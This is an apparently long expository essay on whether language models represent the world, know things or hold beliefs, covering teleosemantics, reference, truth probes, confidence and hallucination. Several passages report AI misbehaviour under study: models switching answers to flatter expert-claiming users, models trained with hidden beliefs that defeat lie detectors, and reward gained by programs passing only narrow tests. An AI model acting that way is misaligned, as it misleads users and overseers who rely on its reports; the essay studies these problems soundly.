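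A model with only pre-training could still represent the real capitals to help it predict text. To continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the true capital and then allow for the writer's likely mistakes. Or it might use only associations between words. To decide between these possibilities, Williams proposes adjusting the activations to match either the real pairs of countries and capitals or the strongest word associations more closely, and seeing which adjustment improves the model's performance more. Performance would mean text prediction for a model with only pre-training, and accuracy of answers for a model trained on human ratings. The real capital and the most strongly associated city probably differ for Australia, which people may mention more often with Sydney than with Canberra, and for Nigeria, whose largest city, Lagos, is not its capital.

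An experiment that Chen and colleagues published in 2023 gives partial evidence of what the internal states are about. They fitted probes for latitude and longitude to two older models, then shifted the models' activations. Moving the activations away from a city's true coordinates made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while moving them closer helped only slightly. This suggests that the models use information about location to answer such questions. But Williams notes that Chen and colleagues scored the models against the true answers, although neither model had been trained on human feedback, and that they didn't test whether the activations match word associations instead.

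### What training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière also use training to explain what a model's internal states are about. They distinguish the model's immediate function, predicting the next token, from functions it may serve by doing so, such as describing the world correctly. Their clearest case is post-training. If raters compare pairs of answers and always choose the more accurate one, training makes accurate answers more likely and reinforces internal states that help produce them by carrying information about the world. Those states acquire the function of tracking the world. The model may still make things up, just as a frog may snap at a bee, because a state can have a function and fail to perform it. The argument applies only to subjects on which the raters cared about accuracy.

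Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that post-training, a "relatively marginal procedure", should decide whether a model's states are about anything, since it isn't what makes language models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive performance and meaning are separate matters, since many simple organisms have states that represent something, and a complex system could produce impressive outputs without having any such states.

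This answers the point about performance, but the view still has a strange consequence. A direction in the activations that corresponds to "farther north" could go through post-training unchanged and become about the world only because training now preserves it for a new reason. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept even stranger cases. If an untrained model's random weights happened to be identical to a trained model's, the two would give the same answers, but the untrained model's states would represent nothing because they have no history. On this view, researchers could not find out what a model's states are about without knowing how it was trained.

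Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about pre-training. They suggest that because there are far more possible descriptions than situations, a model may predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorizing descriptions. Training would then favor internal states that track the situation. Their main example is Othello-GPT, which uses an internal representation of the board to predict legal moves. They expect the argument to hold only in limited domains, where predicting text gives the right kind of learning signal.

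Othello may be too convenient an example, because a list of legal moves determines the board exactly. Training can therefore never reward the network for being wrong about the board but right about the text. Ordinary writing includes mistakes, lies and fiction, and training on it rewards a model for predicting them. This weakens the case that a model's internal states are about the world if it has only been pre-trained, even if its activations contain an accurate map.

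Coelho Mollo and Millière add that training on images doesn't automatically give a model internal states about the world. CLIP is trained to match images with captions, and it may have no states whose function is to track anything beyond those matches. A model trained only on text can acquire states about the world if its training selects for them.

### The world or people's beliefs about it

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies the teleosemantic standard and gets a different result. It concludes that the activations of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that post-training redirects them toward human beliefs, which reach the model through texts and raters' judgments. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) similarly objects that a model's history of selection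 gets its connection to the world from the raters.

Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, and a company continues to train its model after the move. Whether the model gets a reward for answering "Warsaw" depends on how the company scores the answer.

| What the score depends on | Is "Warsaw" rewarded? |
|---|---|
| The next word in a typical text | Yes |
| A rater who hasn't heard of the move | Yes |
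| A rater who looks up the decree | No |
| An answer key from before the move | Yes |

Only the rater who looks up the decree penalizes "Warsaw", and even then the decree affects the score by changing what the rater believes. A fly, by contrast, feeds the frog regardless of what anyone believes about flies.

Those who think the internal states are about the world can answer that this argument would also apply to people. A schoolchild may learn the capital of Poland from a teacher who rewards answers that match the teacher's own beliefs, but we still take the child's thoughts to be about Poland rather than about those beliefs. If the rater is trying to reward true answers and usually succeeds, the truth helps explain which answers training reinforces.

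But the child already has thoughts about places and people from seeing the world and acting in it, and can relate Poland to them. A model that learns only from text starts without such thoughts. In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves call the model's complete dependence on other people a substantial difference from the biological case. Cojocariu adds that teleosemantics became credible as an account of organisms that evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, and that it explains much less when a system is selected for producing adequate language.

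"Human beliefs" also needs a more exact definition. A chatbot may report that many people think Sydney is the capital of Australia and still give the capital as Canberra. If its internal states represent human beliefs, these can't simply be the most common ones. They would have to be the beliefs of the people whose judgments shaped the training, and where those people are well informed, their beliefs rarely differ from the facts. In those cases, the two accounts predict almost all the same answers and differ only in how they explain the wrong ones.

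The conference paper's argument is stronger when raters judge answers by what they already think. When they check answers against independent evidence, there is a stronger case that the model's internal states are about the world. For a model that has only been pre-trained, both the paper and Williams take text prediction as the standard, although Williams allows that the model may have states about the world that help it predict text.

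*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* is less skeptical than its title suggests. It argues that, at least when it comes to understanding, a system can deal competently with matters in the world without having internal states about the world.

### Rewards that don't depend on a rater

Some post-training uses a program instead of raters to check the results. Judging from the arguments about selection, this training should weaken the claim that post-training can only make a model's states represent human beliefs.

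Suppose a model learns to write programs that sort numbers in ascending order, and the programs are tested. A program that puts 10 before 9 fails, even if every programmer believes it is correct. Training therefore favors internal states that help the model anticipate what the code will do. On a teleosemantic account, those states could represent the behavior of programs, and their errors would be errors about that behavior.

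People still influence the result, because they usually choose the tests. If a test uses only three lists, a model can get the reward with a program that works only for those three, and its internal states may then have the function of passing the test. If the recorded solution to a mathematics problem is wrong, a model will get the reward for the wrong answer. A program that checks every step of a formal proof makes such errors less likely, although someone still has to state the theorem correctly.

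Mathematics also raises a problem for the information condition. Millière and Buckner explain this condition in terms of what causes a state, but many philosophers think that numbers don't cause anything. The checker's verdict is caused by the symbols in the proof and the rules in the program, so a teleosemantic account might say that training on proofs produces states about symbols and rules. It would then need a further argument to show that these states are about numbers.

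Experiments offer a more direct connection. If a laboratory made the molecules a model proposed, measured them, and used the results to reward the model, the model's success would depend on how the molecules behaved. The closest example Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss is robotics. They mention systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language and records of movement. They argue that training preserves some internal states because those states help the system choose actions that have the intended effects.

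In SayCan, an earlier robot system, a language model broke instructions into steps for a robot, but nobody trained the model further on whether the robot succeeded. So according to Coelho Mollo and Millière, the robot added nothing to what the model's states represent. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's states wouldn't represent anything new just because it could run code or operate laboratory equipment. The results would have to shape its training, or at least select among its states in some other way.

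This kind of training wouldn't change everything in the model. Rewarding a model for writing correct sorting programs gives no reason to think that its activation for Dresden is about a city in Germany. Some of a model's states may be about programs, others about text, and others about what its raters believe.

### Names passed from speaker to speaker

The words a model produces may refer to things without selection. In the 1970s, the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that names refer through a history of use. Someone names a person or place, others pick up the name, and later speakers can use it to refer to the same person or place without having encountered them. A speaker can do this while knowing almost nothing about what is named, or while having false beliefs about it. Someone who thinks that Dresden is in Poland is still talking about Dresden, which is why the belief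 is false.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that words from language models can refer in the same way. Millière and Buckner explain that this argument requires models to count as members of a linguistic community with the right historical connections. If they do, "Dresden" in a model's answer refers to the city, whatever the model was rewarded for during training.

Kripke, however, required speakers to intend to use a name for the same thing as the people they learned it from, and it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Millière and Buckner report two replies from 2025. Koch argues that the model's design can replace the intention, because developers build the model to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp drops the requirement and compares the model with people who refer to something involuntarily.

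*Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) considers the idea that language models are like photocopiers or printing presses. It argues that even new text from a model can inherit its meaning from the human text the model learned from. But a model can also invent a name for something new, such as one part of a picture it has just made out of typed characters. No earlier speaker used that name for that thing, so the name cannot inherit its reference from human text. It might still refer if the model had beliefs and intentions of its own, but then the model would be more than a printing press.

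Even if the argument from inherited reference succeeds, it applies to words, not activations. The word "Dresden" in an atlas's index refers to the city, but the printing press had no internal state about the city. A model's answer could likewise be wrong about Dresden without the model containing a mistaken map.

### A model of acceptable text

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant treats a language model the way philosophers of science treat a scientific model or a city map, as something people use to draw conclusions about something else. On this view, norms of proper use determine what the model represents. Someone who uses a map of Lisbon to find their way around Brussels is misusing the map, and their intention doesn't make it a map of Brussels.

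Ruyant concludes that a language model represents a class of appropriate texts. The model's makers define this class when they filter the training data and decide which answers to reward. A conversation with a chatbot is a fiction about how such an exchange might go. Users can turn it into something real, for instance by sending an email the model has drafted. People who take the chatbot's answers as direct statements about the world misuse it.

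Ruyant gives three reasons but admits they are debatable. Tokens are often fragments of words, such as "und", "es" and "ired" in "undesired", and a fragment of a word doesn't stand for a part of the thing the word names. The models learn from text, not from direct data about the world. And their makers call them language models, not world models.

None of these reasons is decisive. The label "Lisbon" can stand for the city even though its letters don't stand for parts of the city, and a language model likewise combines the tokens of a name. Learning from text would rule out content about the world only if indirect connections didn't count, which is the disputed premise behind the octopus thought experiment. A model's makers may call it a "language model" and still train it to be factually accurate. If norms determine what a model represents, the norm of accuracy matters too. Ruyant counts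 factual constraints among the things that make a text appropriate, but denies that they make the text represent the world directly.

Ruyant is also asking a different question, about what the whole model represents for the people who use it. Teleosemantics is about what a state inside the model represents because of its role there. Neuroscientists could use recordings from a rat's place cells to test their equipment, and the cells would still represent the rat's location. Similarly, a chatbot could be a tool for producing acceptable text and still contain states that represent cities.

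### Swapping left and right

Relabelling provides another argument against deriving content from text alone. In an exact mirror image of our world, people would use the word "left" for the side we call right. Their medical books, like ours, would contain the sentence that most people's hearts lie slightly to the left, and it would be true in both worlds. All their other sentences would match ours too, so their language models could have exactly the same weights as ours. The word statistics therefore don't determine which direction "left" stands for.

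The argument also works for things other than directions. Let I be the ordinary assignment of words to things, and let π be a rule that exchanges things with one another, for example Paris with a certain teapot. We can then define a new assignment:

I′(word) = π(I(word))

We also have to reinterpret words for relations. "Lies west of" applies to two things under I′ exactly when it originally applied to the things they replaced. Every sentence that was true is still true, even though "Paris" now stands for a teapot. The text hasn't changed, so counting words can't distinguish the two assignments. This is close to Newman's point that structure alone doesn't determine which things have it.

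The argument is a problem for the idea that a word's place in a network of related concepts is enough to determine what the word refers to. It is less of a problem for the broader view that such a network gives words their meaning. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 paper in which Piantadosi and Hill argue that language models can learn meanings of this kind. Reference can't be all there is to meaning, because "perpetual motion machine" has a meaning even though no such machine exists.

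Theories that appeal to history have a better answer. Paris, unlike the teapot, influenced what people wrote about Paris. Likewise, the models in our world and in its mirror image learned from texts about different bodies and streets. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that word statistics don't determine content, since they already say that identical weights can represent different things. Human sentences can be relabelled in the same way, so anyone who thinks that people succeed in talking about Paris must appeal to something besides the pattern of their words, such as perception, action or history, and of these three a text-only model has only history.

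### Meaning without representation

Inferentialists explain meaning by starting from a sentence's role in reasoning, not from links between words and things. For example, anyone who accepts "Dresden lies east of Paris" should also accept that Paris lies west of Dresden, and should give up the first claim if a reliable survey shows otherwise. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that language models fit this view, and describes truth and reference as parts of the practice of using language rather than connections to something outside it.

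The paper argues partly from the fact that a text-only model has access to the world only through the people who provide its data and feedback. Those people can distort the facts, so nothing guarantees that the model represents the world. The paper also says that false answers are consistent with its view that these systems don't work by representing things. But a representation doesn't need a guarantee of accuracy. Teleosemantics requires that representations can be wrong, so false answers alone can't show that a model represents nothing.

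Interventions on activations don't refute inferentialism either. Researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the Claude model's activations. A defender of representation can say that the model then represented an ant, while an inferentialist can say that it drew the conclusion that follows from "ant". Both descriptions predict the same answer, six legs.

Inferentialism also faces a difficulty with language models, because inferences can be right or wrong, and Millière and Buckner note that it is unclear whether statistical patterns can provide the norms that make them so or only imitate those norms. If meaning depends on what follows from a sentence, the models that treated equivalent sets of clues differently in Vafa and colleagues' seating puzzles had at best an unstable grasp of the clues, even when they solved individual puzzles correctly.

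An inferentialist can still say that "Warsaw" would become the wrong answer if Poland moved its capital to Kraków. People who use the word "capital" accept that an official decree can settle which city is the capital, even if they haven't heard of the decree. The way they use the word therefore leaves "Warsaw" open to correction, and a model that is given the decree in its prompt and still answers "Warsaw" has made a wrong inference.

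## Whether a correct output counts as knowledge

Someone who picks Warsaw at random from a list of cities has named Poland's capital correctly but doesn't know what the capital is. On the traditional account, knowledge requires a belief that is both true and justified, meaning held on good grounds of some kind.

The truth condition is easy to check on subjects with a ground truth, and language models often meet it. The belief condition is harder to check because it's unclear whether anything in a model counts as a belief. If justification requires believers to be able to state their grounds, a model's answer is justified only when the grounds it gives are what led to the answer. Reliabilists instead consider a belief justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't describe the process.

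In 1963 Edmund Gettier persuaded most philosophers that a justified true belief isn't always knowledge. A common example is a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Someone who glances at it forms a true belief about the time. The belief is justified, because looking at a clock is normally a good way to tell the time, but it is true only by luck.

### A garden in Okayama

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in January 2026 that language models can have knowledge of a limited kind. On her account, a model has "instrumental" beliefs tied to the task it performs, and its reliability in a given context justifies them. It can know something in this sense without a world model.

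In Paul's example, a traveler asks a chatbot for the name of the famous landscape garden in Okayama, a city in western Japan, and it correctly answers "Korakuen". We can plausibly credit the model with an instrumental belief if it also answers related questions correctly, such as which city Korakuen is in. The belief is justified if the model usually gets questions of this kind right. None of this requires the model to represent the garden's ponds or the way there from the station.

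How reliable the model is depends on which questions are grouped together. If it names the right garden for 98 of 100 large Japanese cities but only 30 of 100 small towns, it is 98% reliable about large cities and 64% reliable about all 200 places. Its answer about Okayama, a large city, belongs to both groups. Reliabilists have this problem with people too, but people's abilities are more familiar, so their limits are easier to guess.

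Paul and Ilker Yildirim had proposed an earlier version of instrumental knowledge. In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson object that this version treats language models as agents when they are only models. A printed guidebook to Okayama is as reliable about gardens as a chatbot, but nobody thinks the guidebook knows anything. If a chatbot does know something, the difference must lie in the belief condition.

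Paul also holds that language models seem to lack world models. This is roughly right if a world model must be able to simulate what would happen under changed conditions, because there is little evidence that general-purpose models can do that. Under the looser definition by Li and colleagues, the claim is too strong for this kind of network, since the ones trained on Othello moves and on random walks through Manhattan use an internal board and street map. The activations of Llama-2-7B also contain some geography, but the locations that probes read from them are typically off by more than the distance from Okayama to Tokyo. A model like that probably names the garden from an association between "Okayama" and "Korakuen", without using their positions. Paul's account of knowledge would still hold if the model had an excellent map of Japan, because its claim is only that knowledge doesn't require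 one.

### Four standards for belief

To find out whether a person thinks rain is more likely than snow, one can offer a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. This doesn't work with a language model, because it can't collect the dollar. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false and affects what the model writes. They propose four standards for such a state, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

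The first is accuracy. The beliefs researchers decode from a model should be mostly true on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs, because those beliefs are supposed to explain why the model does well. Researchers can test this with "Paris is in France", but not with "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" or "humans have free will", because nobody can say whether those are true.

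A coherent model that believes Paris is in France should disbelieve that Paris is not in France. It should also give the same verdict when a sentence is reworded, as when "the cup is to the right of the dog" becomes "the dog is to the left of the cup". The decoding method must also work on combinations of sentences. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, a coherent model shouldn't believe that the number of stars in the Milky Way is both even and odd, even though nobody knows which it is.

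Uniformity requires the same decoding to work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Use requires that the state guide the model's output, as with the interventions on activations for "spider" and "France".

Accuracy on well-settled facts isn't enough to show that a probe detects truth, because true statements of this kind share other properties. "Paris is in France" is true, but it is also easy to verify online and widely believed in Western countries. A probe with a perfect score could be detecting any of these properties. On disputed questions, a statement can have one of them without the others, but there is no answer key to check which one the probe detects.

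### Probes that failed on "not"

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell fitted probes to true and false statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Alan Turing invented the power loom". The probes did well even on subjects they had not been fitted to, so they seemed to satisfy both accuracy and uniformity. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, an early model from Meta, and then tried sentences containing "not".

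The probes classified 81–83% of statements about science correctly, depending on the layer. On negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right only 37–41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on data that also included the original science statements and hundreds of negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated science statements rose only to 53–60%.

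A probe that ignored "not" would label a sentence and its negation the same way. It would then be right about the negation only when it was wrong about the original, roughly 18% of the time. The actual scores lie between that and guessing. The probes were apparently detecting something that goes along with truth in simple sentences, perhaps how well the words fit together. "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" fit together equally well in a sentence denying that the Earth orbits the sun.

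Later work has partly repaired the failure. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger and colleagues (2024) separated two directions, one that distinguishes true from false sentences in general and one that reverses when a sentence contains "not". Their classifier correctly labelled 94% of simple statements. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) used sentences about cities and also found that Llama-2 has separate directions for truth and for whether a sentence contains "not".

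In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the original failure to the models. They fitted probes to affirmative sentences on six subjects and tested them on the negations, counting any result better than chance as a success. The probes failed on all six subjects with Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six with the version of Llama-3.1-70B trained to follow instructions.

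Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that was fitted to sentences like "The city of Paris is in France". It classified such sentences almost perfectly from the fourth of 32 layers onward. From the fourth to the tenth layer, however, it got sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia" almost exactly backwards, with an AUC near 0. From the middle layers on, it classified both kinds well. Early layers seem to encode whether a sentence affirms or denies something, and later layers seem to combine this with the fact. Levinstein and Herrmann had used layers near the end of their model, so an early layer can't explain their result, though their weaker model or more complicated probes might.

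The direction that Poulis and colleagues found for simple facts was less reliable, even in the later layers, when the model had to work something out. One test sentence was "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. To judge it, the model has to locate each city and count those in Germany. For these sentences and for arithmetic, truth became readable in later layers than it did for simple facts, and the directions were less stable from layer to layer.

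### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested uniformity more broadly with Llama-3.3-70B. They used five kinds of statement, whose truth depends on definitions, observation, logic, a work of fiction, or ethics. Probes fitted to any one kind worked well on the others.

This breadth makes it less clear that the probes detect truth about the world. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true in *The Lord of the Rings*, but Frodo never existed. The ethical statements describe behavior such as telling a jury the correct information, and their labels are based on what people generally recognize as ethical. The property common to all five kinds may be closer to "people would accept this here" than to "this is so".

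The probes failed almost completely when the model changed its answers to agree with users. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again as a user who claimed expertise, such as a mathematics PhD from Berkeley, and had already chosen an answer. Probes fitted to the five kinds of truth could hardly distinguish cases where the model switched to the user's answer from cases where it kept its own, with an AUC of about 0.55. A probe fitted to all the data together did well, so some general direction exists, but fitting a probe to simple facts doesn't find it.

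To test the use standard, Ying and colleagues changed the model's activations. Moving them along a direction specific to one kind of statement made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, but moving them along a general direction made its performance slightly worse. The general direction therefore does well on uniformity and badly on use, while the specific ones do the reverse. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, the same state must have both properties.

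Detecting a deliberate lie is even harder, because researchers need to know what the model believes before they can score the detector. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to have hidden beliefs that showed up in their written reasoning. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had been told to lie. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

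### How confident a model is

Belief also comes in degrees, and a model's uncertainty matters when someone relies on its answer. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish three ways to measure this uncertainty, using the question of who directed *Fight Club* as an example.

Researchers can ask the model how confident it is that David Fincher directed a particular film, and take the reply, say 75%, at face value. They can also ask who directed the film 100 times and count the answers. If 40 are Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, the model's confidence in Fincher is about 40%. Or they can present the claim, ask "True or false?", and use the probability that the model gives to "True" as the next word.

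These methods measure different things, so their results may differ. A model might output "Fincher" every time and still output a confidence of 75%, because people often write that number when they are fairly sure.

A common check is calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 80% are true. This makes its probabilities useful whether or not they reflect degrees of belief. But a model could also be calibrated because it imitates a well-calibrated person, so calibration doesn't show that the model has degrees of belief.

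Keeling and Street argue that when scientists attribute confidence to a model, they generally mean it literally. They consider it plausible that models have states of confidence, though the evidence is inconclusive. They also argue that even if models do have them, the usual ways of measuring them may generally give wrong results.

### Why models guess

Many false answers result from how developers train and test models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered July 3, June 15 and January 1, but the right date is in the autumn. Each answer looks like a fact, and only the disagreement among them shows that the model was guessing. Such confident falsehoods are called hallucinations.

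Kalai and colleagues show that pre-training produces such errors even if every sentence in the training data is true. They compare writing a valid statement with the simpler task of deciding whether a given statement is valid. Leaving out correction terms that are often small,

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in deciding

If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, a program trained on that data can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. It will make mistakes about 50% of the time when it has to label dates as right or wrong and half of them are right. It will be wrong about twice as often, almost 100% of the time, when it has to write the date itself.

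How often this happens depends on how many facts are rare. Suppose a collection of text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing implies that about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people whose birthday hasn't appeared yet. A model that has only been pre-trained should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This assumes that the facts follow no pattern and that the model's probabilities roughly match how often things occur in the text.

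Not every model has to hallucinate. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers could say "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training could make language models more likely to do the same, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers care about discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit.

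Suppose two models take a test of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Both can reliably answer the same 60 questions but can do no better than chance on the other 40. One guesses on those 40 and gets about 10 right. The other answers "I don't know" to all 40.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that guesses | Model that says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 70 | 60 |
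| 1 point | 40 | 60 |
| 3 points | −20 | 60 |

Without a penalty, the model that gives 30 false answers wins by 10 points. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. With a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points, so a model that is 75% sure has an expected score of 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as for "I don't know". A penalty on an ordinary test would only change which model scores highest. If developers also used the penalty in training, they would reward models for answering only when they are confident enough.

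The arithmetic shows what such tests reward, but not how much of the hallucination in current chatbots results from them. A high test score is also poor evidence of knowledge, because the 10 lucky answers count as much as the 60 that the model knew.

### Claims without their evidence

When a botanist writes that a plant flowers in May, readers assume that somebody saw it flower. A language model can write the same sentence because similar sentences are common in its training data. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that models reproduce the form of a claim without the justification for it. They use the word "epistemia" for when plausible language replaces the evaluation of evidence, so that people feel they know something without having judged it.

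They compare human judgment with text generation in seven stages and find a gap at each: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and values. At the grounding stage, for example, people hear the tone in "say that again and see what happens" and recognize a threat, which a model that gets only a transcript may miss. At the parsing stage, people perceive a situation, whereas a model's tokenizer only cuts text into pieces.

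Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that language models have no representations of the world, only patterns in text, and that nothing in the algorithm distinguishes true continuations from false ones. These claims are hard to reconcile with the experiments. Text statistics can contain a good deal of geography, and probes can separate true from false sentences about simple facts in several models. Their point about evidence doesn't depend on these stronger claims, because a model may have an internal state that distinguishes "Korakuen is in Okayama" from "Korakuen is in Kyoto" and still have no record of which texts it learned this from or whether those texts were reliable.

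People lose track of their sources too. Most of us know that Paris is in France but couldn't say who told us. But usually we can look it up, and other people correct us if we are wrong.

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, a reply published in July, accept the warning but think the comparison behind it is badly constructed. It compares a person who has a body, a history, colleagues and institutions with a model that lacks its search tools, its users and the organizations that decide what happens to its output. They argue that much of the gap comes from this choice. People on their own also misjudge their confidence and mistake correlation for cause, and science is reliable largely because of written records, repeated experiments and critics.

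They also doubt that the stages correspond at all. Writing a legal argument by hand requires moving a pen, but describing the movement more precisely won't reveal whether the argument is sound. Similarly, in their view, tokenization is a step in producing text rather than a poor form of perception, and whether that text contributes to knowledge depends on how people interpret, check and use it. Telescopes are indispensable to astronomy, even though they don't see as astronomers do, because astronomers have procedures for using them and challenging the results.

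Cabitza and Colombo ask whether the whole practice produces knowledge, rather than what the model knows. Their question is often more useful, but what the model knows still matters. Astronomers can rely on a telescope partly because they know how it distorts an image, and a chatbot's users similarly need to know when it is likely to be guessing. Often nobody checks its answer, so the practice consists of little more than the model and a reader.

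### What search and citations add

A chatbot with a search tool can find a page about Korakuen, add the text to its prompt and cite the page in its answer. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think such additions make a system "more convincing rather than more knowing". Cabitza and Colombo treat retrieval as part of the practice that people should judge.

A citation can restore the link to evidence only if the page exists, is a good source and supports the sentence it is attached to. For the page to be the model's own grounds for an answer, the answer must also depend on it. A model could instead answer from what it learned in training and add a suitable page afterwards. Researchers could test for this by editing the retrieved text, for example by changing a garden's opening time from eight to nine. If the answer changes too, the model is using the source.

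The last condition matters less for the traveler. Someone who opens the page and reads that the garden is in Okayama has ordinary grounds for believing it, however the chatbot arrived at its answer. Someone who sees the link but doesn't open it has only the chatbot's general reliability as grounds, the grounds given in Paul's account. The link may also make the answer look better supported than it is.

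Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that their analysis covers models that retrieve documents. If a search finds nothing useful and the test gives no credit for "I don't know", guessing still has the higher expected score.

A citation can't supply a kind of evidence that doesn't exist. If a chatbot writes that Korakuen is the most beautiful garden in Japan and cites a travel writer, the page shows only that the writer thinks so.

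## What can serve as a standard when there is no single right answer

There is no answer key for which Japanese garden is the most beautiful, what Cleopatra ate on the day she turned 30, or who will win the 2030 World Cup. Saying that there is no objective data would mean something different in each case, and different things would make an answer wrong.

| Question | Why nobody has an answer key | What a wrong answer would be |
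|---|---|---|
| What did Cleopatra eat on the day she turned 30? | The evidence is lost | One that differs from what she ate |
| Will Brazil win the 2030 World Cup? | It hasn't happened yet | One that the result contradicts |
| Is it rude in Japan to stand chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice? | Custom decides, and customs vary and change | One that doesn't fit Japanese custom |
| Is Korakuen the most beautiful garden in Japan? | People dispute whether there is a fact to record | Disputed too |

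Cleopatra's meal is as definite a fact as the location of Dresden, so the answer "figs" is right or wrong even if nobody ever finds out which. We can still rule out some answers, such as potatoes, which then grew only in the Americas.

A careful forecaster might give Brazil a 20% chance of winning. We will eventually learn whether Brazil wins, but that single result won't show whether 20% was the right probability. Kölbel (2003), in *Faultless Disagreement*, mentions that on some views of probability, two people who start from different assumptions can share all their evidence and still reasonably disagree about whether Brazil will *probably* win.

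The correct way to use chopsticks in Japan depends on how people there use them. A visitor or a Japanese child can be wrong about this, but it's hard to see how everyone in Japan could be. The meanings of words also depend on how people use them. Researchers can make an answer key for such questions by asking enough people, as long as they specify which people and when.

Many questions have answers that can be checked only in part. Whether the Treaty of Versailles was too harsh depends on what Germany could afford to pay, on what would have happened under a milder treaty, and on a moral judgment. A historian can check what a chatbot writes about Germany's finances even if nobody can check its verdict on the treaty.

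### Disagreement without a mistake

If two friends agree to leave a 12% tip but work out different amounts, at least one of them has made a mistake. Few people would say the same if the friends disagreed about whether sushi is delicious. The philosopher Crispin Wright uses both examples in *Alethic pluralism, deflationism, and faultless disagreement* (2021). He points out that when we call one opinion about sushi as good as another, we mean that there is no truth to guess at, rather than that the truth is hidden.

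In a faultless disagreement, as the philosopher Kölbel defines it, one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. For example, Olivia thinks Matisse was a better artist than Picasso, Felicity thinks Picasso was better, and both know the paintings well. But a disagreement about taste can involve a mistake, such as when someone compares the looks of two film stars but has forgotten one of the faces.

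Kölbel also gives a short proof that no disagreement is faultless. If Matisse was better, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he wasn't, Olivia does. Either way, one of them has made a mistake, because believing something untrue is a mistake, and the same reasoning applies to disagreements about subjects other than art.

Realists accept the proof and conclude that either Olivia or Felicity is wrong, even if nobody can find out which. Kölbel objects that this doesn't explain why people who disagree about the number of chairs in a room start counting, while people who disagree about sardines see no need to investigate. Davis (2015) defends a milder version in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*, in which only one person is right but neither has to have reasoned badly or lacked information. Kölbel thinks this leaves unexplained how someone with all the evidence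 and no flaw in their thinking could end up with a false belief.

Another possible solution is to say that "Matisse is better" only means "I prefer Matisse", so Olivia and Felicity don't disagree. But suppose Olivia spends a day looking at paintings and changes her mind. She may now think that her old belief that Matisse was better was false, but that her old belief that she preferred him was true. That would be impossible if they were the same belief.

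Kölbel's own solution is relativism. A belief is true or false from a perspective, and people are mistaken only if they believe something that is not true from their own perspective. Perspectives can differ on whether chocolate ice cream is tasty, but not on how many chairs there are.

Wright argues that this doesn't work either. If Olivia judges Felicity's belief from her own perspective, it is false, so Felicity is still mistaken. If Olivia judges it from Felicity's perspective, it is true, but then they disagree no more than someone in New York who calls the weather hot and someone in Scotland who calls it cool.

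### Wright's test

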